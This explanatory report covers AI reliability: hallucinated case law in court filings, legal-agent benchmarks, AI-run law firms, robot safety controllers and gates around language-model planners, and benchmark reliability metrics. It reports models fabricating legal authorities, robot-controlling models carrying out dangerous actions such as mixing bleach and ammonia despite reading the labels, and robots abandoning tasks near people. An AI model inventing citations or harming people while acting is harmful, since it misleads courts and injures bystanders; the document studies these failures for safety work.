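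In June 2023, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had cited decisions invented by ChatGPT and then made misleading statements to the court about them.

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about hallucinations, which are false content that a model presents as fact. The list had 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,398 by early May 2026 and, according to Vaquill, 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

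None of these figures is an error rate, which would be the number of filings with invented material divided by the number of filings prepared with AI. Nobody knows either number. The list tripled in under ten months, but if people also filed three times as many AI-assisted documents, the risk per document stayed the same. The list also leaves out invented citations that no court noticed, and it can grow just because judges and opponents check more carefully.

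Most of the list's US entries do not involve a punished lawyer. People without a lawyer account for 885 entries and lawyers for 587, and only 116 of those 587 record a professional sanction. Many of the others record warnings or orders to explain. The pattern is similar in Britain, where Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors.

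Invented authorities can harm clients. When a judge in Maine struck out a lawyer's brief, the client lost the use of its arguments. Invented authorities have also appeared in decisions. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on them, and in May, Georgia's highest court set aside a trial court's order in a criminal case. Prosecutors make these errors too. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Crown Prosecution Service in England has more than once cited a fictitious case to the High Court, although the court decided that the latest one did not affect the outcome.

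Banning ChatGPT would not solve the problem. Only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers list a tool. About 57 of those list ChatGPT or a GPT model, but some 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers. A firm therefore has to check citations the same way whichever tool produced them.

A firm also needs a plan for errors it discovers after filing. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The safest course is to tell the court and the opponent at once what the error was and where it came from.

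### How well legal tools and agents do

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Their definition of hallucination included citing real sources that did not support the tool's claim, so most of these errors may not have been invented cases.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave newer systems a stricter test, using 413 questions about US law written by practising lawyers. Each question came with a list of points a correct answer must include, 9.4 on average. The thirteen agents tested could search the web and a database of court decisions, and had up to three hours per question. An answer counted as fully correct only if it included every point on the list and its cited sources passed a check.

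| Model | Fully correct | Partial credit | Fully correct without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2% | 80.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

Few answers failed solely because of a bad source. Averaged over all 13 agents, about 73% of answers failed, but only 4.3% of all answers failed for that reason alone. Correcting every bad citation would therefore have fixed about one failed answer in 17. About 41% of failed answers lacked at least one of the most important elements, such as the central legal conclusion.

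The five checks examine only what a draft contains, so a draft whose citations are all correct can still leave out the exception that decides the case. The lawyer therefore also has to look for missing authorities, especially those against the client, since lawyers in the United States and England have a duty to tell the court about binding decisions of that kind.

Agents got 20.4% of questions fully right when they had to reconcile several or conflicting authorities, and 29.9% otherwise. They did best in health law, at 44.2%, and worst in family law, at 14.9%. A firm that has tested an agent on one kind of law can't assume it will do as well on another.

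The scores are somewhat uncertain because a language model graded the answers and each agent tried each question only once. In a trial, the grader's verdicts matched those of a majority of lawyers for about 87% of answers, roughly as often as individual lawyers agreed with one another. The models came out between February and June 2026, so today's best probably score higher. However, the questions all had objective answers, unlike decisions about strategy or settlement.

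Like the agents that skipped verification tools, legal agents can reach a correct answer through faulty work, which a lawyer who checks only the conclusion would miss. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) traces the errors of 18 legal agents step by step, using 27 error types, and finds that some reach the right answer for the wrong reason.

Research is now cheap. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $3 per question and cited 8.6 sources on average. If we assume, for illustration, that a lawyer needs 15 minutes to read each source, checking one answer takes over two hours. Software can check in seconds whether the sources exist and the quotations match, but reading the sources takes up most of the time.

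### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law avoids much of this cost by limiting itself to a narrow task, helping businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. In spring 2025, it became the first purely AI-based firm authorised by the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The authorisation process took eight months, according to the Law Gazette.

The system drafts payment reminders, formal letters threatening legal action, and claim forms. The law firm Deneys describes how it also checks company records and limitation periods, the deadlines for bringing a claim. The SRA's statement sets out these conditions:

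- The system takes a step only if the client has approved it.
- It cannot propose case law, because of the risk of hallucinations.
- Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces and for anything that goes wrong.
- The firm supervises and monitors the system, with closer oversight of claims during the launch phase.
- The firm must have insurance to protect clients.

The ban on case law removes the most notorious kind of error with little loss, since a small debt claim often depends on whether the customer received the goods and paid for them. But if the customer raises a legal defence, the client may need help that the system cannot give. A client can also approve every step of a hopeless claim, because Garfield, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*, gives no advice on whether a claim is likely to succeed.

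A client such as a builder knows whether a customer has paid, but probably not whether a claim form states the right legal basis. Garfield therefore has further controls. Its co-founder, Philip Young, told Thomas (2026, *Future of law*) that a rule-based system controls the language model and that a lawyer checks any document the model helped to create before it goes out.

Young says that lawyers now rarely change the documents they review, and that human review may soon be more of a risk than a benefit. He gives no figures, and a low correction rate alone does not show that the documents are good. Garfield should test its reviewers with planted errors before it drops human review.

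In February 2026, the SRA authorised another AI-based firm, LawFairy, which assesses people's eligibility for visas and citizenship. It applies fixed rules where the law is clear and flags questions of judgement for a person. Sönke Lund, a lawyer interviewed by Thomas, warns that such a system may miss an exception. Someone could lose their right to stay in a country as a result, so LawFairy needs stronger evidence of reliability than a service that sends payment reminders.

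### What courts and bar associations require

The most detailed rules for agents come from the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court. Lawyers must not let an agent file documents on its own, communicate with the court or make statements on their behalf. An agent also needs safeguards and human review before it sends client information outside the firm. Lawyers must provide more oversight when an agent has more freedom. Catching invented cases is not enough to meet the duty of competence.

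California's guidance applies existing professional duties to AI, and so does an Alabama opinion summarised in National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). An Oregon opinion covers agents that talk to potential clients. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the opinion requires the lawyer to supervise the company that provides the agent, rather than treating the agent as the lawyer's assistant. This makes sense because nobody can discipline an agent, but the company can answer questions and change its product.

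Courts disagree about whether lawyers should have to certify their checks. Florida has changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* considered requiring a certificate about AI use in all its cases but decided against it. A certificate may remind a lawyer to check, but a lawyer who signs a filing is already responsible for it.

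The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has proposed different rules on AI use for legal arguments and for evidence. Its interim report would not require lawyers to declare AI use in legal arguments if a named lawyer takes responsibility for them, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. In October 2026, the council recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in their evidence, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The distinction is sensible because a judge can look up a cited decision but has no way to check what a witness would have written without AI.

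### People who cannot afford a lawyer

Each of these safeguards takes a lawyer's time, which many people cannot pay for. According to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access*, Garfield says businesses often see claims under £10,000 as too expensive to pursue. Garfield's prices start at £2 for a polite reminder. Paul Philip, then head of the SRA, argued that regulators "cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge" on services that could help people who cannot pay for a lawyer.

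An invented example shows when the argument is strong. A sole trader is owed £500 and has an 80% chance of recovering it, so the claim is worth £400 on average. A solicitor would charge £600, so the trader would give up. An AI service charges £50, but its mistakes lose 5% of the claims that would otherwise succeed, which reduces the average recovery by £20. Having a lawyer check every document would prevent most of that loss but cost another £150, so the trader is better off without the check. However, the calculation leaves out the customer, who may have to defend a claim for money they do not owe.

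Strict limits on law firms also do not stop people from asking a general chatbot, which may have no rule against proposing case law and no solicitor responsible for its output. The many entries for self-represented people in both lists suggest that this already happens. It does not always help them. An Iowa appeals court refused to consider issues that a self-represented person had supported with invented cases. Judges are also struggling with the volume of AI-drafted claims. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, a senior English judge, has suggested a strict page limit.

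The cheapest checks could be available to everyone. A court's filing website could look up each citation and show the filer which decisions it cannot find. It should still accept the document and flag it for the judge, because someone without a lawyer might otherwise miss a deadline just because the database is incomplete. A person would still have to judge whether a decision supports the argument. A lawyer's limited time is better spent on that, or on claims where a mistake could cause someone to lose their home or their right to stay in the country.

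## Robots: keeping physical actions within safe limits

A robot arm swinging towards someone's hand leaves only a fraction of a second to act, while a court filing can wait overnight for a lawyer. Nobody can reverse a collision, and compensation doesn't undo an injury such as a broken wrist.

Failing closed also works differently for robots, because a moving machine may have no safe state to stop in. When a payment check crashes, the money stays safely in the account. But a car that stops in the fast lane may get hit from behind, a two-legged robot falls over if its motors lose power, and an arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil above a child is still dangerous. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe response for each situation in advance, such as pulling over or setting the pan down before stopping.

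### From slow planner to safety stop

A robot that uses a language model usually has several layers, which work at very different speeds.

| Layer | What it does | Typical time for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, a language model | Decides to clear the table and picks the next object | Seconds or longer |
| Action model | Turns "pick up the cup" into movements | Fractions of a second |
| Motor controller | Keeps each joint on course | About a millisecond |
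| Safety stop | Brakes when a sensor detects someone too close or a person presses a button | Milliseconds, whatever the other layers are doing |

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the top two layers of a Google DeepMind system. A reasoning model plans the steps, and a vision-language-action model carries them out by converting camera images and instructions into motor commands. Other developers let a general model such as GPT-6 Astra command a robot arm directly. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an NVIDIA test in which Astra succeeded far more often than a leading vision-language-action model but took about 285 times as long per call.

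The safety stop needs its own sensor and its own connection to the brakes. If it ran through the planner, a bad plan or a crashed program could disable it.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

A safe set is the collection of states from which a robot can still avoid harm. For a robot driving straight at an obstacle, the state consists of its distance $d$ and its speed $v$. If the robot reacts after a time $t$ and then brakes at a rate $a$, it covers $vt$ before the brakes engage. Braking takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/(2a)$. The robot is in the safe set if

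$$d \ge vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A hypothetical warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s². It travels 0.30 metres before it starts braking and another 0.375 metres while braking, so it needs about 0.68 metres to stop. At double the speed it needs 2.1 metres, more than three times as much, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

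If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, they cover another 1.12 metres before it stops, so the robot needs about 1.8 metres in all.

The formula also shows why a language model cannot control a robot's brakes. In early tests by Zhu and colleagues, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds to judge one proposed action. A robot that waited for that judgement would travel 30 metres before it began to brake.

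### A limit on every command

A control barrier function turns the safe set into a limit on each command. It is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the warehouse robot,

$$h = d - vt - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The controller accepts a command only if $h$ does not shrink too fast:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -kh,$$

where $k$ sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. Far from the obstacle, $h$ is large and almost any command passes. At the edge of the safe set, $h$ is zero and may not fall any further, so the robot stays inside.

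For a stationary obstacle, the distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration $u$. Substituting both gives

$$u \le \frac{kh - v}{t + v/a}.$$

With $k = 2$ per second, the robot driving at 1.5 metres per second faces these limits.

| Distance to the obstacle | Margin $h$ | What the controller allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.33 m | Speeding up by at most 1.6 m/s² |
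| 1.0 m | 0.33 m | Only braking, at 1.2 m/s² or more |
| 0.68 m | 0 | Only braking, at 2.1 m/s² or more |

Even at the edge, the required braking is below the robot's maximum of 3 m/s², so the robot can always brake hard enough. The derivation assumes that commands take effect immediately and keeps the reaction distance as a reserve.

If the planner requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² at a distance of 2 metres, the controller passes the command unchanged. At 1 metre, the controller replaces it with braking. The limit holds even if the planner is wrong or is following an instruction that an attacker planted.

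### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies the same idea to whole controllers. A complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple backup that engineers can test exhaustively or prove correct. A monitor switches control to the backup before the system reaches a state in which the backup could no longer keep it safe.

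The monitor has to account for how the robot could move before the next check. Suppose the warehouse robot is 0.8 metres from a shelf and needs 0.68 metres to stop. It is safe for now, but the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the complex controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime. By the next check, the robot could be 0.64 metres from the shelf and moving at 1.7 m/s. It would then need 0.82 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch controllers now.

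A gate in front of a payment system only has to block payments. Simplex needs a second controller that can take over, because a robot without a controller keeps moving or falls over. For the warehouse robot, this simple controller can brake. A legged robot needs one that can bring it into a stable stance, and such a controller is much harder to prove correct.

### Rules about objects and roads

Distance limits don't stop a robot from pouring water onto a laptop. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent such hazards with AgentSpec, the rule language described earlier. They used SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks with both dangerous instructions and harmless counterparts.

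Without rules, the agent completed 15% of the tasks that risked an electric shock and 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping something. With 12 rules covering 250 dangerous tasks, it completed none in any of the ten hazard categories, although in one category it had completed none even without rules. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which covers 96 of the dangerous tasks, stops the agent from pouring onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants.

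As in the code tests, the researchers based the rules on the dangers in the benchmark, so the zeros do not show how many hazards the rules would miss in a real kitchen. Dantas and colleagues report a household study in which monitoring during execution cut unsafe actions by 65%, but they note that such monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

OpenAI's o1 model also wrote household rules, but the paper describes their success in two ways. Its evaluation reports that the rules stopped 95.6% of dangerous cases. Its abstract calls the same figure precision, the share of interventions that were justified, and gives a recall of 71%, which would mean that the rules missed 29% of the hazards. One rule wrongly banned all pouring, including watering a plant, and another did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe.

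Wang and colleagues tested driving rules in eight situations where Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, had broken a traffic law, crashed or got stuck. The simulated car passed every run with rules that an earlier project had written for these situations, but it passed only five of the eight situations with o1's rules. The failures involved red and yellow lights, and a speed limit for fog and rain that o1 had applied only to the fast lane.

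One of o1's successful rules is worrying because it makes the car stop suddenly when an obstacle is within 5 metres. By the stopping formula, a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 19 km/h or less. Above that speed, the rule acts too late for a stationary obstacle, and a sudden stop may cause a collision from behind. The human-written rule instead adjusts the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Success on eight known faults is also weak evidence of general road safety. Waymo's driving record, covered in a later section, is better evidence.

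### What current models do with a robot arm

Zhu and colleagues tested recent general models on RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot arm. In one task, the robot has to put a cup on a coaster, and a laptop lies between them. In another, the robot is lifting a dumbbell to drop into a laundry basket when a cat jumps into the basket. People judged whether each run caused harm, finished the task safely, or stayed safe without finishing it. Near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, counted as harm.

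The researchers then added LEASH, which gives the planner a written safety policy and places three gates around the planner. The first gate checks the user's instruction, the second checks each proposed action, and the third runs just before the gripper opens or pours. At each gate, a second model rates the safety of the step from the current camera images, and a low score blocks the step. The table shows results before and after adding LEASH.

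| Model | Harmful runs, simulation | Safe successes, simulation | Harmful runs out of 13, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0.0% | 79.0% → 80.8% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% | 5 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% | 2 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% | Not tested |
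| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 → 5 |

The gates used a fast model that returns only a score, so they added less than 2% to an average task time of about four minutes. Safe successes rose for every model. In the customer-service tests, by contrast, a verifier stopped forbidden actions but hardly any task ended safely. Part of the reason may be that a robot can often reach the same goal by another route, for example by carrying the cup around the laptop.

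The real arm caused no harm in 13 runs, but with so few runs, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 21%. The experiment also did not separate the effect of the gates from that of the written policy. In simulation, the first gate blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, and the planner, which had been given the policy, refused the rest.

Much of the remaining difficulty involves working near people. With LEASH, the four best models each safely completed 11 of the 13 real tasks and failed to complete the same two: moving a cleaver around a hand and handing someone a small knife. In some runs, the model raised the arm and then abandoned the task. The two GPT models in this group rarely declined such tasks in simulation, so simulation can understate how often a robot will refuse to work beside a person. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service tested on a separate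 set of simulated tasks, did no harm but succeeded safely in only 28% of runs.

Models also refuse far less often when they control a robot than when they answer in text. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models five dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a power bank in water. Seven models refused 73% of the requests in text. Six of them refused in 18% of 612 trials when they directed the grippers of a real two-armed robot.

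Missing information explains only part of this gap. With the information that the black brick was a power bank, models in the study refused 68 of 70 times when they had to write a robot's plan in text, but never when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 real trials, and in 18 of those 21 it still tried to mix them. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. The usual control loop prompts the model for one motion after another and, without a gate on the instruction, has no step for considering whether to carry it out at all.

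Users can also cause harm with innocent requests. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested agents in simulation with requests that were safe in most places but dangerous in the scene in front of the camera, such as wiping a power strip with a wet cloth. Between 71% and 100% of these requests ended in an unsafe state, depending on the model and its settings, and no agent refused or asked for confirmation. GPT-6 Astra's unsafe rate rose from 71% to 94% when it had more time to reason, perhaps because it became better at finishing the task.

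The same model caused harm in 11% of the simulated RoboRisk runs without LEASH. The two benchmarks use different tasks and different software around the model, and both contain far more hazards than an ordinary day's work, so neither figure predicts how often a robot would cause harm in a home.

Specialised action models have a related problem. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe and unsafe scenes that require the same movements. It reports that a model trained only on safe tasks can become more skilful without learning to avoid the unsafe versions, so it carries out more of them.

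### Recognising danger in time

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a model recognises physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that the best result on the first version was 84.3% agreement with the desired answers, reached by a model using a set of written rules generated from data.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues built scenarios for the second version from US hospital injury reports (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92% of the time on average. They did worse at judging whether an action would make things safer, with a top score of 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 points lower from video than from text.

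Another test gave models a physical limit, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle. The models pointed to a forbidden object in at least 38.6% of cases. Extra training on just 200 examples reduced the error rate of one of Google's robotics models below that of every competitor, so this weakness may be fairly easy to reduce.

To prevent an injury, a robot must both recognise the danger and act in time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment for preventing an injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average. In that time the warehouse robot travels 1.1 metres, which is more than its stopping distance.

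These models are now more than a year old. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) calls the newer Gemini Robotics ER 2 Google DeepMind's safest robotics model so far and says it can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. The announcement also introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe steps and asks for help when unsure. Hansen and Xu report an average error of 0.96 seconds on a different timing test, which involves finding the moment when a key event occurs in a video. The model's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids its use for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport. A developer can use the model's warning as an extra reason to stop, but still needs an independent safety stop.

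### What standards and EU law ask

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the finished installation. The 2025 edition specifies the safety functions in more detail and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could endanger people. It also includes previously separate guidance on robots that share a workspace with people.

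That guidance includes two methods that suit different robots. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must keep enough distance to stop before it reaches a person, as in the stopping-distance calculation. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch someone, but only with a force and pressure below set limits. A light arm can use the second method to hand over a box, but the method doesn't protect people if the arm is holding a sharp blade.

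A related standard, ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. At performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, the limit is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. With LEASH, GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in 4 of 276 simulated runs, which at four minutes each total less than 19 hours. The two rates are not directly comparable because the benchmark places a hazard in every task, but even 19 hours without harm would be far too little evidence to show that a system meets the limit. Engineers can show this for a simple braking circuit because they know its parts and how each one fails.

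These rules fit humanoids poorly. The standard emergency stop for a robot arm is to cut the power, which can make a humanoid fall on someone. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and whose behaviour can change as they learn. A machine whose behaviour changes in this way must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and a fixed limit outside the model can help keep it there.

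### When the robot does not see the person

The proof that a barrier function will stop a robot in time assumes that the distance, speed, reaction time and braking rate are correct. Suppose a person standing behind a pallet, half a metre from the warehouse robot's path, steps out. The sensor has measured 5 metres to the far wall, so the controller calculates a margin of 4.3 metres and lets the robot speed up. The true margin is already negative, so the robot hits the person even though every calculation is correct.

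The other inputs can be wrong too. If a heavy load halves the braking rate, the robot needs 1.05 metres to stop instead of 0.68.

A second sensor helps less than one might expect. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one approaching person in 1,000, together they would miss one in a million only if their errors were independent. The errors are not independent when a pallet hides the person from both sensors.

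Rules about objects depend on perception in the same way. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6 Sol never recognised a baby doll as a doll, or even as human-shaped, and described it as "a white bag-like object", so a rule against bringing a knife near a child would not have activated. Models also seldom looked again. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the robot had started the task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first image.

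A more cautious design assumes that a person might be about to walk out of any space the robot cannot see. If the warehouse robot can see only half a metre past a corner, and someone might approach at 1.6 metres per second, the stopping formula limits it to about 0.23 metres per second. At that speed it takes more than four seconds to cover a metre, and it may be useless in a warehouse with many such corners. Moving the pallets or mounting a sensor above the corner would let the robot see farther, so it could drive faster under the same safety rule.

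## Reading a benchmark result before relying on it

The same model can get very different scores, as GPT-6 Astra did on two robot benchmarks, because a score also depends on the tasks, the software around the model and the grading. Anyone using a score to decide what an agent may do on its own should first check the benchmark's description for five things.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
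| What did the testers run? | The exact model version, the program around it, its tools and its reasoning setting |
| How often did they run it? | Several runs of each task, and the share of tasks that succeeded every time |
| Under what faults? | Timeouts, changed data formats, missing records and reworded requests |
| Who graded the runs? | Code, people or another model, and how often a second check found the grading wrong |
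| Did the actions take effect? | A comparison of the database before and after each run |

If the description leaves out any of these, the score may still help rank models roughly, but it is weak evidence about how a particular agent will behave in a particular company.

### The score belongs to a whole configuration

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Under its strictest measure, a model passes a set only if it answers all four questions correctly in each of four runs, 16 answers in all. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 35% of the sets at a low reasoning setting and 68% at its highest. A company that lowers the setting to save money therefore cannot rely on the 68% figure.

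The program around the model also affects the result. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran each of five models on business tasks inside two different programs. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 28.6% of the interactive cases with the program made for it and 35.4% with a simpler one that all five models shared. Qwen3.8-Flash had similar totals with both of its programs, 62.1% and 59.3%, but it solved 134 of 570 cases with only one of them, counting a case as solved if at least two of three runs succeeded.

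Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. After a change to the prompt, the model or a tool, the operator has to retest whatever the change affects.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a task on which each run succeeds independently with probability $p$,

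$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

If an agent has a $p = 0.9$ chance of success on each independent run, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs (pass@8) is almost exactly 100%, but its chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8) is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. As the number of runs $k$ grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall, so a reader has to know which metric a headline result uses and for how many runs.

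In practice, testers estimate both from a limited number of runs. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six, and only five of them avoid the failed run, so pass^4 is 33%. Every choice of four includes a success, so pass@4 is 100%.

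An average over many tasks cannot replace these repeated runs. Suppose two agents both score 90% on a benchmark. The first has a 90% chance of completing each task on any run, so it completes only 43% of tasks eight times in a row (pass^8). The second completes the same nine tasks in ten on every run and always fails the rest, so its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to deploy, because its operator can find the tasks it fails and keep them away from it. PhysicianBench reported the share of tasks completed in all three runs, which helps readers tell such agents apart.

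In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A simulated customer supplied details when the agent asked, and software then checked whether the database had the right changes and no others.

| Model | Correct in a single run | Correct in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
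| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 scored almost the same on a single run, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every run for more than twice as many tasks. Claude Opus 5 handled nearly half of the tasks dependably. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks, which would look excellent in a report that gave only pass@20.

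Pass@k matters more than pass^k when someone can check several attempts before any of them takes effect. On the software tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 9. A company that can test five drafts and keep the best one would do better with Claude Opus 5.5, but GPT-6 Astra's consistency matters more if the agent's first attempt goes straight to a bank.

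### Princeton's four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They ran every task five times and also repeated the tests under altered conditions.

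| Dimension | How the study measured it | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Compared the results, steps and costs of identical runs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and reworded each request five ways | Faults and formats already caused most models little trouble; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | Better calibration, mixed results on telling successes from failures |
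| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate their severity | Far fewer broken rules |

The study scores the consistency of results by taking the share $\hat p$ of successful runs for each task and averaging $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four. A task also scores 1 if the agent fails all five runs, so a high consistency score is desirable only if accuracy is also high.

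Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but to vary their order. This can be harmless, but it matters if a policy requires one step before another, such as an identity check before a refund. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 scores 0.95 and 0.97 for robustness on the two benchmarks, but only 0.61 and 0.84 for consistency, a score that includes variation in steps and costs.

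An operator who wants to use an agent's confidence to decide when to escalate needs evidence of both calibration and discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose an agent is right on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot separate the tasks it should keep from those it should hand over. With a threshold of 75% it escalates nothing, and with a threshold of 94.5% it escalates everything. For this reason, the study's predictability results cover both measures. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it did not, and it fell for some of the newest models.

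The study used 26 airline tasks, so each task shifts accuracy by almost four percentage points. The researchers also turned off random sampling where they could, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than those tested.

### When the agent has to find the evidence itself

Lin and colleagues built the SafeActBench benchmark to test whether an agent establishes the facts that justify an action before taking it. In one example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge. If it looks up a different charge for the same amount and then refunds the right one, the run counts as a failure even though the customer gets the correct refund.

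The benchmark has 656 cases in six fields, including healthcare, legal and financial work, and customer service. Five models ran in two programs each, and each of these ten configurations attempted every case three times. The table shows the two most successful models among those that have a program from their own developer and scored above 96% on judging proposed actions.

| Kind of case | Number of cases | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
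|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a proposed action | 86 | 97.7% | 96.5% |
| Investigate, then correctly hold back | 175 | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 60.3% | 52.7% |
| Take several actions in a fixed order | 132 | 60.6% | 58.3% |
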